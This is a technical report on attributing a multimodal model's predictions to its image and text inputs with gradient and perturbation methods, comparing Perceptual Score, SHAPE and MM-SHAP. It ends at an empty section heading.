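# Measuring how much each input modality contributes to a prediction, with gradients and with perturbations

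## What a modality score is and where it came from

A multimodal model makes a single prediction from more than one kind of input, such as a photograph and a typed question. A modality score estimates how much one kind of input contributed to that prediction. Most such scores come from two families of methods. Gradient-based methods calculate how fast the model's output would change if the input changed very slightly. Perturbation-based methods remove, mask or swap part of the input and measure how much the output changes. Researchers mostly want these scores to detect unimodal collapse, in which a model that accepts several kinds of input relies almost wholly on one of them. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) gives the example of a model that answers "How many...?" questions with "two" because that was the most frequent answer in its training data.

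The arithmetic is easiest to see in an early system for visual question answering, the task of answering a typed question about a picture. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering*, built a model that turns the question into one list of numbers and the picture into another, joins the two lists, and multiplies the result by a table of learned weights to get a score for each possible answer. Since that last step is linear, every answer's score is exactly a sum,

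$$r = \mathbf{M}_w \mathbf{x}_w + \mathbf{M}_v \mathbf{x}_v,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_w$ holds the word features, $\mathbf{x}_v$ the visual features, and $\mathbf{M}_w$ and $\mathbf{M}_v$ the weights on each. Given a photograph of a baseball game and the question "what are they doing", the model correctly answered "playing baseball" with a score of 10.67. The words supplied 8.66 of that and the image 2.01.

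The image accounts for only about 19% of the winning score, but it changed the answer. On the words alone, the model's top answer was "playing wii" (10.62), and "playing baseball" was not in the top three. The image added 2.01 to "playing baseball" and at most 0.05 to "playing wii", which would otherwise have won. Even here, where the whole computation is visible, whether the model "used the picture" depends on what "used" means.

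### The basic terms

A modality is one kind of input to a model, such as image, text, audio or page layout. Broader definitions exist, and they disagree on borderline cases. *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022) defines a modality as a way of perceiving or expressing a natural phenomenon. *What is Multimodality?* (Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank, 2021) ties the definition to the task, which is multimodal when its inputs or outputs differ in representation or consist of "distinct types of atomic units of information". The definition affects how many modalities are counted, so anyone who reports a percentage per modality has chosen one, explicitly or not. For example, two different numerical encodings of the same text are two modalities under a machine-centred definition but one under a human-centred one (*Survey of Action Recognition, Spotting and Spatio-Temporal Localization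 in Soccer*, 2023).

The target score is the single output number being explained. It is often a logit, the raw score a model computes for a class or word before converting its scores to probabilities. The 10.67 above is a logit. An attribution is a number a method assigns to one part of the input for its contribution to one output. These parts can be pixels, image regions, words or time steps. *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) calls them the "atoms" of a modality.

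A gradient is the change in the target score per unit of change in one input feature, for a very small change. A feature with a large gradient can still contribute less to the score than a feature with a small one. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient for $x_2$ is almost ten times the gradient for $x_1$, but if the investor puts 50,000 into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$, then $x_1$ contributes 52,500 to the final capital and $x_2$ only 10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradients local attributions and the contributions global attributions. A contribution is measured from a baseline, the input that stands for missing information. In this example the baseline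 is an investment of zero. For a picture it might be a black image, and for a sentence a row of mask tokens.

The fusion layer is the layer at which a model first combines the representations of different modalities. Each internal feature belongs to one modality before this layer, but can combine several after it. The image-and-text model LXMERT fuses early, with layers that pass information between its image and language encoders. CLIP fuses late, processing image and text in separate encoders and combining only their final representations.

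### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The usual way to show which part of an image affected a model's answer is a heatmap laid over the image. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) computed such maps for a model that was given a photograph of a hydrant and the question "What color is the firehydrant?". The map highlighted the red lower part for the answer "red", the yellow cap for "yellow", and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red". These maps show which regions mattered, but they would look much the same whether the image had supplied a tenth of each answer's score or nine tenths, because a map has a brightest region either way.

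A modality score instead measures how much the image as a whole mattered to the prediction. It applies to a particular model and, in most versions, a particular input.

Another question, about the data, is whether the image contains any useful information. The standard test is to train a new model without one of the inputs. Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015), in *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*, called models that receive only the question "blind" and included them among their baselines. In the results that Zhou and colleagues list for a large question-answering dataset, an image-only model got 28% of open-ended questions right, a question-only model 48%, and a comparable model with both inputs 53%. The effect of adding the image varied by question type. It lowered accuracy from 36.7% to 33.7% on questions that ask for a number, but raised it from 27.1% to 37.4% on questions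 outside the number and yes/no groups. These figures indicate how well the answers can be predicted from the questions alone, but they don't directly measure how much a model trained on both inputs relies on the image. Such a model may use the image even where the question would have been enough.

Large recent models make this confusion more tempting, because it is easy to leave out the picture and measure accuracy without it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks of visual understanding. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy, and they often described an image in detail anyway. The researchers also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared,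 and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A correct answer on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model used the picture. Accuracy without the image also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy dropped markedly, so the 70–80% should not be read as a modality share for text.

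Part of the problem is that accuracy doesn't show how strongly a model supports its answer. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) deleted a substantial fraction of the image tokens from open-source models and saw only a slight fall in performance on a widely used benchmark, but the models' internal support for the correct answer could weaken while the answer stayed the same. Models can also answer without a picture in more than one way. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied two open-source models and distinguished cases where a model answers from regularities in the text from cases where it builds false visual content internally and answers from that.

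A model's own report of which inputs it needed is also unreliable. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) compares such reports from ten models with the models' performance when an input is missing, and the two differ sharply. On all four tasks, the models' behaviour showed a need for both inputs more often than their reports did.

Some scores fall between the second and third questions. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) defines a modality's contribution as its share of the unique information, which is the information in the model's internal features that only one modality provides. This share is not the same as how much the model relies on the modality. If a caption repeats exactly what the picture shows, neither provides unique information, so the formula divides zero by zero, even though the model may be using both.

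### From saliency maps to modality scores

Gradients have been used to explain individual decisions since at least 2009, when Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues wrote *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. Existing methods ranked features for a whole dataset at once, so they instead took the gradient of the predicted class probability at one data point. They tested this on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Across the test compounds, a substructure called an epoxide generally pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic", but in steroids it did not. This matched what toxicologists already knew, and a single global ranking would have missed it. Baehrens and colleagues also described contemporary work that left features out and compared the predictions, so the perturbation approach is about as old. They recognised that the main weakness of gradients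 is that they are zero where the predicted probability is at its maximum, however much the features matter.

Researchers applied both ideas to deep image classifiers in late 2013. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to test whether the network located the object or merely used its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" fall steeply, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". A month later, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used gradients instead. They computed the slope of the class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass, and plotted the sizes of those slopes as an image-specific "saliency map".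 They aimed only to rank the pixels of one image by their influence on the score, which is also what most later heatmaps do.

The word "saliency" has an older meaning in vision research that is still in use. In that sense, a saliency map predicts where people will look in a picture, and researchers check it against eye-tracking records. Both senses can appear in one study. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019), for example, examines the internal representations of networks that predict where people look. In the rest of this report, saliency refers to what affects a model's output.

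Visual question answering required the methods to handle two modalities. In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016) asked which words a model "listens to" and which pixels it "looks at", and applied a gradient method and occlusion to both. For occlusion, they dropped one word at a time from the question, covered one cell at a time of a 16-by-16 grid on the image, and recorded the change in the probability of the original answer. Question words such as "what" and "where" scored highest, followed by adjectives and nouns. They compared the image maps with records of the regions that people chose to unblur to answer the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the gradient method and 0.17 for occlusion, against 0.62 between one person and another. These correlations, too, depend only on ranks, so dividing every value in an image map by a hundred would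 not change them. Goyal and colleagues produced one map for the words and one for the pixels, but no number comparing the importance of the two modalities.

Selvaraju and colleagues followed within months with Grad-CAM, which generalised an earlier technique that worked only for networks with a particular final structure. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to weight that layer's feature maps, and it produces a coarse heatmap (14 by 14 cells in the networks they used) for any chosen answer. It became a common way to illustrate visual question answering, but its heatmap, too, covers only the image.

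The single number per modality has a different origin. Zhou and colleagues could report one in 2015 only because their model simply added up a contribution from each modality. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) call such a model "multimodally additive". They showed how to find the additive model closest to any given model, to test whether interactions between image and text improve its predictions. In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) wrote that earlier techniques concentrate on the importance of features, whereas theirs concerns "the importance of a modality as a whole". They swapped one modality's content between test examples and measured the loss of accuracy. Across several datasets, newer and more accurate models tended to depend less on the visual input than their predecessors did. *SHAPE* (2022) introduced the use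 of Shapley values, which average a modality's effect over the orders in which the modalities can be added. Parcalabescu and Frank computed Shapley values for single words and image patches, then added them up by modality.

A modality score gives the total contribution of each input, which a heatmap lacks, but it doesn't show where in the input the evidence lies. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a medical classifier that predicted a collapsed lung although the written report ruled it out. Their method assigned 86.8% of the attribution to the image, 12% to the text and 1.2% to the two jointly. This suggests looking for the fault in the image first, but an image may properly decide a diagnosis, and the percentage doesn't distinguish good visual evidence from bad. The fault became clear only when they edited a tube-related cue out of the image and the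 prediction changed.

### Why pixels and words resist comparison

All the pixels in a heatmap have the same units and range, so an error that affects them all equally doesn't change their ranking. It can change a modality score, which compares inputs with different units. The gradient for a pixel is the change in the model's score per unit of brightness, while the gradient for a word is the change per unit along some coordinate of the word's internal representation. Suppose a programmer stores brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, and adjusts the network so that it computes exactly the same answers. Every pixel gradient becomes 255 times larger. The heatmap looks the same, but the image's total grows 255-fold relative to the text's.

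Occlusion avoids the problem of differing units because it measures everything as a change in the target score, but the experimenter has to decide how much to remove. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, covering one grid cell removes 1/256 of the picture, while dropping one word from "What color are the girl's shoes?" removes a sixth of the question. A grey patch also leaves a hole in the picture, whereas a dropped word leaves a shorter and perhaps ungrammatical sentence. Their gradient method also treated the modalities differently, altering the image gradients to get sharper maps but leaving the language gradients unchanged.

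Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that one cannot meaningfully add up gradients or attention weights by modality, and they prefer Shapley values because these sum to the model's output. Their objection is sound for plain gradients but weaker for gradient methods that measure from a baseline, since some of these, as Ancona and colleagues note, also produce attributions that sum to the change in the target score. Even when attributions sum correctly, one must still decide how finely to divide each modality. Parcalabescu and Frank divide the image into more patches for longer texts and fewer for shorter ones, which came to 16 patches for most of their examples. This evens out the number of pieces in each modality, but it does not establish that a sixteenth of a photograph and one word of a caption are equivalent units.

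## Choosing the output to explain: a model's score or its accuracy

Anyone who covers a picture to see how much a model needed it must first decide which change to record. One option is the change in the model's own output for that input, for example the fall in its score for the answer "red". The other is the change in how often the model is right over a whole dataset. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, treats this choice as independent of how a method removes input and how it summarises the effects. Write $F(x_S)$ for the model's output when it receives only the parts $S$ of an input $x$, and $\ell$ for a loss, a measure of how far an output is from the correct answer $y$. A method can then track, among other things,

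$$u_x(S) = F(x_S), \qquad v_{xy}(S) = -\ell(F(x_S), y), \qquad v(S) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(X_S), Y)\big].$$

The output $u_x$ can be computed without knowing the correct answer, and occlusion and most Shapley-value methods measure how it changes. The prediction loss $v_{xy}$ shows whether a part of the input made one output better or worse. The dataset loss $v$ averages the prediction loss over all examples. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the average loss is one minus the accuracy.

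Suppose a question has two possible answers, and covering the picture lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.95 to 0.55. The model still answers correctly, so its accuracy doesn't change. On another question the probability falls only from 0.51 to 0.49, but the answer becomes wrong, so accuracy on that question drops from 1 to 0, the largest change possible.

### The Perceptual Score

The Perceptual Score of Gat and colleagues is based on accuracy. For one test example, it takes 1 if the model $f$ answers correctly and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the average result after replacing modality $M$ with the same modality from a randomly drawn test example $j$:

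$$P_{f,x,y}(M) = \mathbb{1}[f(x)=y] - \mathbb{E}_{j}\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(x^{\setminus M}, x_j^{M})=y\big].$$

Here $x^{\setminus M}$ is the example without $M$. The dataset's score is the average of these differences divided by a normalising constant $Z$. Gat and colleagues chose shuffling because it has no settings to tune, and they drew five replacements per example.

On the question-answering dataset VQAv2, LXMERT answered 68.97% of questions correctly. Replacing the image with one from another example lowered its accuracy by 32.51 points, to 36.46%, and replacing the question instead lowered it by 41.56 points, to 27.41%. The drops can't be read as each modality's share of the accuracy, because a question that needs both inputs counts toward both drops. They add up to 74.07 points, which is more than the original accuracy.

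Gat and colleagues offer two choices of $Z$. Task normalisation divides by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common training answer, here $100 - 31.42 = 68.58$ points. LXMERT then scores 47.4% for the image and 60.6% for the question. Model normalisation divides by the model's own accuracy, which is 68.97% for LXMERT, and the scores become 47.1% and 60.3%. The two sets of scores nearly agree only because the divisors happen to be close. For LMH, a less accurate model designed to rely less on patterns in the questions, the image score is 38.5% with task normalisation and 48.6% with model normalisation. LMH therefore depends on the image less than LXMERT under task normalisation, but slightly more under model normalisation.

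The normalisation also affects conclusions about types of question. LXMERT's image drop is 20.7 points on yes/no questions and 44.1 on questions that are neither yes/no nor number questions. Gat and colleagues conclude that models mostly ignore the picture on yes/no questions. The model-normalised scores fit that conclusion, at 24.3% for yes/no questions and 72.4% for the others. The task-normalised scores, 41.0% and 45.6%, hardly fit it, because task normalisation accounts for how often a guess on a yes/no question is right.

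Their clearest result is on VQA-CP, a rearranged dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test questions. The most accurate model they tested, CSS, answered 83.11% of yes/no questions correctly with the right image and 82.52% with a random one. LMH's accuracy fell by 13.27 points with the same swap. CSS creates extra training examples by masking objects or words and changing the answers, which evened out the answers in training. For questions beginning "is a", the correct answer was always "yes" in LMH's training data and always "no" in the test. CSS's training data had equal numbers of each, and CSS answered "no" 99% of the time in the test, against 63% for LMH. Gat and colleagues then trained LMH on the samples from CSS's training, but left the images and questions unaltered. Its overall accuracy rose from 52.23% to 57.54%, within 0.4 points of CSS. The gain evidently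 came from the balance of answers, with little from better use of the images.

The choice of performance metric can also reverse a comparison between models. Gat and colleagues compared two visual dialogue models, FGA and LS, which rank candidate replies, on two standard metrics. FGA had the higher model-normalised question score (51.3% against 30.5%) under the metric based on the rank of a single correct reply, but LS had the higher score (63.1% against 45.1%) under the metric that credits several acceptable replies.

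### Swaps within a class and between classes

A random swap can bring in a picture that supports the same answer as the original or one that supports a different answer. *SHAPE* argues that the Perceptual Score loses information by mixing the two. In its derivation, the score is an average over swapped-in content $x^{2}$ of a quantity built from

$$\Delta = P(y^*, x^{1} \mid x^{2}) - P(y^*, x^{1}),$$

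where $x^1$ is the content left in place and $y^*$ the model's prediction. $\Delta$ should be positive when $x^2$ comes from the same class as $x^1$ and negative when it comes from another, so *SHAPE* expects the two effects to cancel. It proposes reporting them separately.

The measurements in *SHAPE* support the separate scores better than they support the claim of cancellation. On a dataset of tweets with images, labelled positive, negative or neutral, replacing the text with text from another class removed 97.3% of an early-fusion model's accuracy, while replacing it with text from the same class removed about 0%. The ordinary score, which uses random swaps from any class, was 65.0%. With three classes of similar size, about two thirds of random swaps come from another class, and two thirds of 97.3 is 64.9. The same-class swaps therefore diluted the effect of the other swaps but did not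 counteract it.

Separating swaps within a class from swaps between classes is more informative on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that a model classifies by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *SHAPE* treats the two sentences as modalities. Replacing the hypothesis with another of the same class reduced an early-fusion model's accuracy by 42.4%, so the model must have been comparing the hypothesis with its premise. A late-fusion model lost only 7.1% from the same swap but 60.7% from swaps between classes, so it was mostly predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. The ordinary scores for the hypothesis, 59.8% and 52.3%, barely reflect this difference.

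### Wrong answers and mismatched captions

Parcalabescu and Frank object to using accuracy at all. If a model misreads a picture and answers wrongly, its accuracy on that example is 0. Without the picture it will probably still be wrong, so the measured importance of the picture is 0, although the picture may have caused the error. In the formula for the Perceptual Score, the first term is 0 whenever the original answer is wrong, so the score for that example can only be zero or negative. A modality that misleads the model therefore looks harmful if the replacement happens to produce the right answer, and unused if it doesn't.

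Their other case is image–sentence alignment, in which a model judges whether a caption fits a picture. Given a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat, a good model answers "mismatch". If the picture is deleted or replaced with a random one, "mismatch" is still correct, so the picture's measured importance is again 0, even if the model compared the two. The problem is less severe over a whole dataset. If a perfect model is tested on equal numbers of matching and mismatched pairs, random images turn nearly all the matches into mismatches, and accuracy falls from 100% to about 50%. Random captions have the same effect, so both modalities score about 50 points however the model weighs them internally.

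Parcalabescu and Frank's Shapley-based score, MM-SHAP, measures each modality's share of the change in the model's output, so it can stay steady while accuracy falls. On a task of judging whether a caption gives the right number of objects, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6% when the wrong captions used small numbers, which are more common in training data, but the text share only fell from 47.3% to 46.4%. This is good evidence that the score measures something other than performance, though a stable share could also hide a change in how the model uses each input.

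Accuracy is still the right measure of whether an input helps a model answer correctly. Measuring it doesn't require access to probabilities, and it can show that a model can solve a benchmark without one of the inputs. SocialIQ, for example, gives a model a video, a question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. Gat and colleagues found that swapping the videos lowered the original baseline's 64.84% accuracy by about 1 point, while swapping the proposed answers lowered it by about 8. A classifier they then trained on the proposed answers alone reached 68.65%. An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier with no training on the task reached 66.7%, because correct answers tended to be positive in sentiment and incorrect ones negative.

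In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used questions about music videos to test models that accept video, audio and text. Removing the audio lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni 7B from 55.2% to 42.1% on questions about sound, but only from 62.0% to 58.0% on questions meant to need both sound and picture. The smaller drop may mean that the model makes little use of the audio on those questions, or that many of them can be answered without it. Fang and colleagues point out that such a drop cannot separate information that only the audio supplies from information that arises when audio and video are combined.

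### Three measurements of LXMERT

Early studies appeared to disagree about which modality LXMERT relies on more. Gat and colleagues' Perceptual Score indicated text, while Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) found in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* that vision matters more. Parcalabescu and Frank agreed that vision matters more and attributed the disagreement to the use of scores based on performance.

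Frank and colleagues tested how much one modality helps a model predict missing content in the other. They used 1,000 photographs with five captions each, where people had linked phrases in the captions to regions of the picture. In one test, they hid the words of a phrase and had the model predict them with the picture intact, with the matching object removed, and with the whole picture removed. In the reverse test, they hid an image region and had the model predict what object it contained, with and without the caption. They recorded the model's losses, which can rise as a prediction weakens even when the top guess doesn't change.

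Across five models, removing the whole picture made word prediction up to 25% worse. Removing the whole caption made region prediction only 1–10% worse, with LXMERT the least affected. Frank and colleagues traced the imbalance partly to the training data. An automatic object detector had labeled the image regions, and its top label agreed with the human one on only 38% of the examples they could check. Text would have helped little in predicting such noisy labels. Evaluating on human labels did not change the pattern, as one would expect if the models had never learned to use text for this task.

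These results don't show that pictures matter more than words for answering questions. When a model predicts a missing word, it still has the rest of the caption, and the test doesn't measure how much that text contributes. The two percentages also come from different tasks and loss functions, so 25% and 10% aren't directly comparable. The trained models differed too, since Frank and colleagues used a version of LXMERT they had trained on image captions under controlled conditions, whereas Parcalabescu and Frank used a version trained for question answering.

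| Source | Task | Change to the input | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gat and colleagues | Answering questions | Swap the image or question | Drop in accuracy | 32.5 points for image, 41.6 for question |
| Frank and colleagues | Predicting hidden words or image regions | Blank out the other modality | Rise in loss | Words up to 25% worse, regions 1–10% worse (five models) |
| Parcalabescu and Frank | Answering questions | Mask words and patches | Share of the change in output | 51.5% text |
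| Parcalabescu and Frank | Matching captions to images | Mask words and patches | Share of the change in output | 41.9% text on average |

Parcalabescu and Frank based their conclusion on the 41.9%, which comes from caption matching. On question answering, the task Gat and colleagues used, their method attributes 51.5% of the contribution to text, which is close to balance. They also removed each input in turn, and accuracy fell from 72.5% with both inputs to 31% without the image and 8% without the question. They attribute the difference between the last two figures largely to the task, since a model can tell what kind of answer to give from a question such as "How many...?" but not from a picture alone.

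The three findings are compatible because any figure for LXMERT's reliance on text applies only to a particular task and measurement. LXMERT can lose more correct answers when the question is wrong, respond about equally to masked words and masked patches, and gain more from pictures when predicting words than from words when labelling pictures. Even within MM-SHAP, its text share ranges from 35.5% on matching captions from one photograph collection to 62.8% when the captions are random.

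### Logit, probability or log-odds

Choosing the model's output over its accuracy leaves open which form of the output to use. Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B, and both logits are 0 when it has neither input. The image adds 5 to A's logit and 3 to B's, and the text adds 4 to A's and nothing to B's. With both inputs the logits are 9 and 3, and the probability of A is 0.998. Removing one modality at a time gives these effects on A:

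| Target score for A | Drop without image | Drop without text | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| Log-odds | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Probability | 0.016 | 0.117 | 12% |
| Correctness of the answer | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The log-odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which for two answers equals the difference between their logits. Measured by the raw logit of A, the image contributes 5, but it also raises the logit of B by 3. Measured by the log-odds, it contributes 2, the amount by which it favours A over B. Measured by the probability, the image appears to add little, because the text alone already brings the probability close to 1.

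Parcalabescu and Frank compare CLIP, whose alignment score is a raw similarity, with models that output the probability of a match. Some of the difference between CLIP's balanced score and the other models' scores could come from the different scales of these outputs.

The choice of target also affects which features appear important. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replaced patches of photographs and mapped the effects on both the logits and the probabilities. For a picture of an elephant, the top three classes were all kinds of elephant, and their logit maps looked alike because the same features support all three. In the probability maps, the ears stood out because they distinguished one kind from the others. A modality's measured contribution can depend on the target in the same way. For example, an image may show that an animal is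 an elephant while the caption identifies which kind.

For gradients, the relation between the targets is exact. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of a class probability $y_c$ from the gradients of all the logits $z_i$. Rearranged, it is

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} = y_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i y_i \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\right).$$

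If a feature raises every logit equally, the gradient of the probability with respect to that feature is zero, but the gradient of the logit is not. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to distort logit heatmaps without changing any prediction. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for Grad-CAM, where the probability map is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's logit map and those of the other classes.

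In the example with answers A and B, the model is so certain that a small change in log-odds moves the probability about 100 times less than it would at 50%. At a single input, this factor is the same for every feature, so dividing the image's total by the sum of both modalities' totals cancels it. Plain gradients of the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds therefore give the same modality share, barring rounding errors. The shares can differ when a method adds up gradients from several inputs, because the factor varies between inputs. This fits an illustrative example from Lerma and Lucas, in which probability and log-probability gave almost identical Grad-CAM maps but different maps for a method that sums gradients along a path.

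All these choices matter for perturbation methods, because they make large changes. Effects near 0 and 1 look small when measured in probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) notes that going from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log-probability by only 0.01, although the logits must move a long way. The same move changes the base-10 log-odds by about 4, compared with about 1 for going from 50% to 90%. Averages of log-odds can therefore depend heavily on cases where the model was already almost certain, while a user who only needs to know whether the answer is reliable may care more about the move from 50% to 90%.

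The choice of output can greatly change a result, as work on activation patching shows. This method copies internal values from one run of a language model into another to find which components matter. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), a ratio measuring how strongly effects concentrate on the last token of a sentence's subject was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the difference between logits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends continuous measures that are linear in the logits for exploration, where partial effects matter, and accepts accuracy for confirming a finding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports both logits and probabilities. Logits reveal components that push an answer down, which probabilities can miss once the answer's probability is near zero. Probabilities allow comparison between models whose logits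 have different scales.

Published advice conflicts on whether to explain an image classifier's probabilities or its logits. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but suggest logits for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from vanishing gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the reverse in its tests, where methods of the Grad-CAM type did better with probabilities and methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. No target is best for every method, so a modality share is hard to interpret without knowing which target was used.

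### Signed and absolute effects

Part of an input can raise or lower the target score. Zintgraf and colleagues measure the change in a class's log-odds when part of the input is unknown, and interpret a positive value as evidence for the class and a negative value as evidence against it. In a photograph that the model labelled "cockatoo", the bird's face was evidence for that label, while parts of its body were evidence against it, probably because those parts resembled a white wolf, the second-ranked class.

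If an image raises the score of the correct answer by 2 on one question and lowers it by 2 on another, its average signed effect is 0 and its average absolute effect is 2. The signed average shows that the image gave no net help, and the absolute average shows that the model used it. MM-SHAP takes absolute values because Parcalabescu and Frank want to know whether a token is active, regardless of which way it moves the prediction. However, random fluctuations don't cancel when absolute values are averaged, so an input with no systematic influence can still get a positive score.

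When the model is wrong, the sign of a modality's contribution can also depend on whether the score being explained is for the model's answer or the correct one. If a model answers "cat" to an image of a dog, the image may have raised the score for "cat" and lowered the score for "dog", so its contribution would be positive for the model's answer and negative for the correct one.

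## Taking gradients at the input or at the fusion layer

A gradient method starts at the target score and works backwards through the model's layers. It can stop at the pixels, at the numbers that represent each word, or at the layer where the model first combines the modalities. Which modality gets the larger share can depend on where the method stops and on whether it uses the plain gradient or multiplies the gradient by the feature's value.

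### From gradient to gradient times input

Let $f(x)$ be the target score for an input with features $x_1, x_2, \dots$. If each feature changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, the first-order Taylor approximation is

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i .$$

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as a feature changes. In a linear model this rate is the same whatever the feature's value, so a feature with a value of zero can have the largest gradient. When a model represents a word as a vector, the gradient is also a vector. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Jacobian Scopes* that its length measures the largest change in the score that a small change of fixed size to the word's vector could cause. This length is the score's sensitivity to the word, which can differ greatly from the word's contribution to the score.

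To estimate contributions, one can apply the same approximation to the change that removes every feature, $\delta_i = -x_i$:

$$f(x) - f(0) \approx \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each term on the right is a gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues note that this product was first used just to sharpen heatmaps. For a linear model without a bias term, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient for $x_i$ is the weight $w_i$, so the terms $w_i x_i$ add up exactly to $f(x)$. For the 2015 question-answering model of Zhou and colleagues, gradient times input would reproduce the model's own split between words and image. If a linear model adds a constant $b$, the terms add up to $f(x)-b$, and no feature gets credit for the constant.

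In a nonlinear model the approximation can be poor, because removing a feature is not a small change. Where the score has levelled off, for example, the gradient is near zero however much the feature mattered. The individual contributions can also be wrong even when they add up to the score. Suppose the score is $\max(0, u - v)$, with an image feature $u = 3$ and a text feature $v = 2$. Gradient times input assigns 3 to the image and −2 to the text, which add up to the score of 1. But removing the image lowers the score by only 1, because the score cannot fall below zero.

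Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, alters the backward pass in networks built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient at units that output zero. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative gradients at these units, which leaves a cleaner picture of the features that raise the score. The result is no longer the derivative of the score, so the Taylor interpretation no longer applies. The method has no effect in parts of a model without rectified linear units, so when Goyal and colleagues used it in their study of question answering, it altered their image gradients but not their word gradients.

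Grad-CAM gets the weight $\alpha_k$ of each feature map $A^k$ by averaging the gradient over all positions, and then computes $\max(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$ at each position. This resembles gradient times input, except that Grad-CAM averages the gradient first and discards negative evidence. Liu and colleagues describe Grad-CAM's maps as more semantically coherent than pixel gradients. Researchers have since applied the method to transformers. *Look Before Acting* (2026) uses it to score image tokens at each layer of models that control robots.

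### Why units matter

Suppose a model computes a score from one pixel $p$ and one text feature $t$ as $f = 0.02\,p + 3\,t$. If $p$ is 200 on a scale from 0 to 255 and $t$ is 1, the score is 7, with 4 from the pixel and 3 from the text. The table shows what happens when a programmer stores the pixel on a different scale and adjusts the model to give the same score.

| Pixel scale | Pixel value | Pixel gradient | Image share, gradient | Pixel gradient times input | Image share, gradient times input |
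|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.7% | 4 | 57% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.784 | 5.1 | 63% | 4 | 57% |
| −1 to 1 | 0.569 | 2.55 | 46% | 1.45 | 33% |

Rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 raises the image's share of the gradients from under 1% to 63%. Gradient times input doesn't change, because each pixel's gradient grows by the same factor that its value shrinks.

The third row shows that gradient times input, though unaffected by a change of scale, changes when the zero point shifts. On a scale from −1 to 1, zero stands for mid-grey instead of black. The score becomes $2.55\,p' + 2.55 + 3\,t$, where $p'$ is the new pixel value, and the constant 2.55 now belongs to neither modality. Image models commonly subtract an average brightness from every pixel, which changes the baseline even though no one has chosen one.

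Plain gradients are safer when everything under comparison has the same units. For example, *STAR* (2026), a study of robot control, compares the gradient inside the region of the object the robot must handle with the gradient over the whole image. Liu and colleagues' results for text-only models suggest that multiplying by the input matters little within one modality. They deleted the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens from a passage and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. Across six models and two datasets, the length of the gradient for that word's logit and gradient times input each found the more influential tokens in six of the twelve comparisons.

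### Pixels, token embeddings or fusion features

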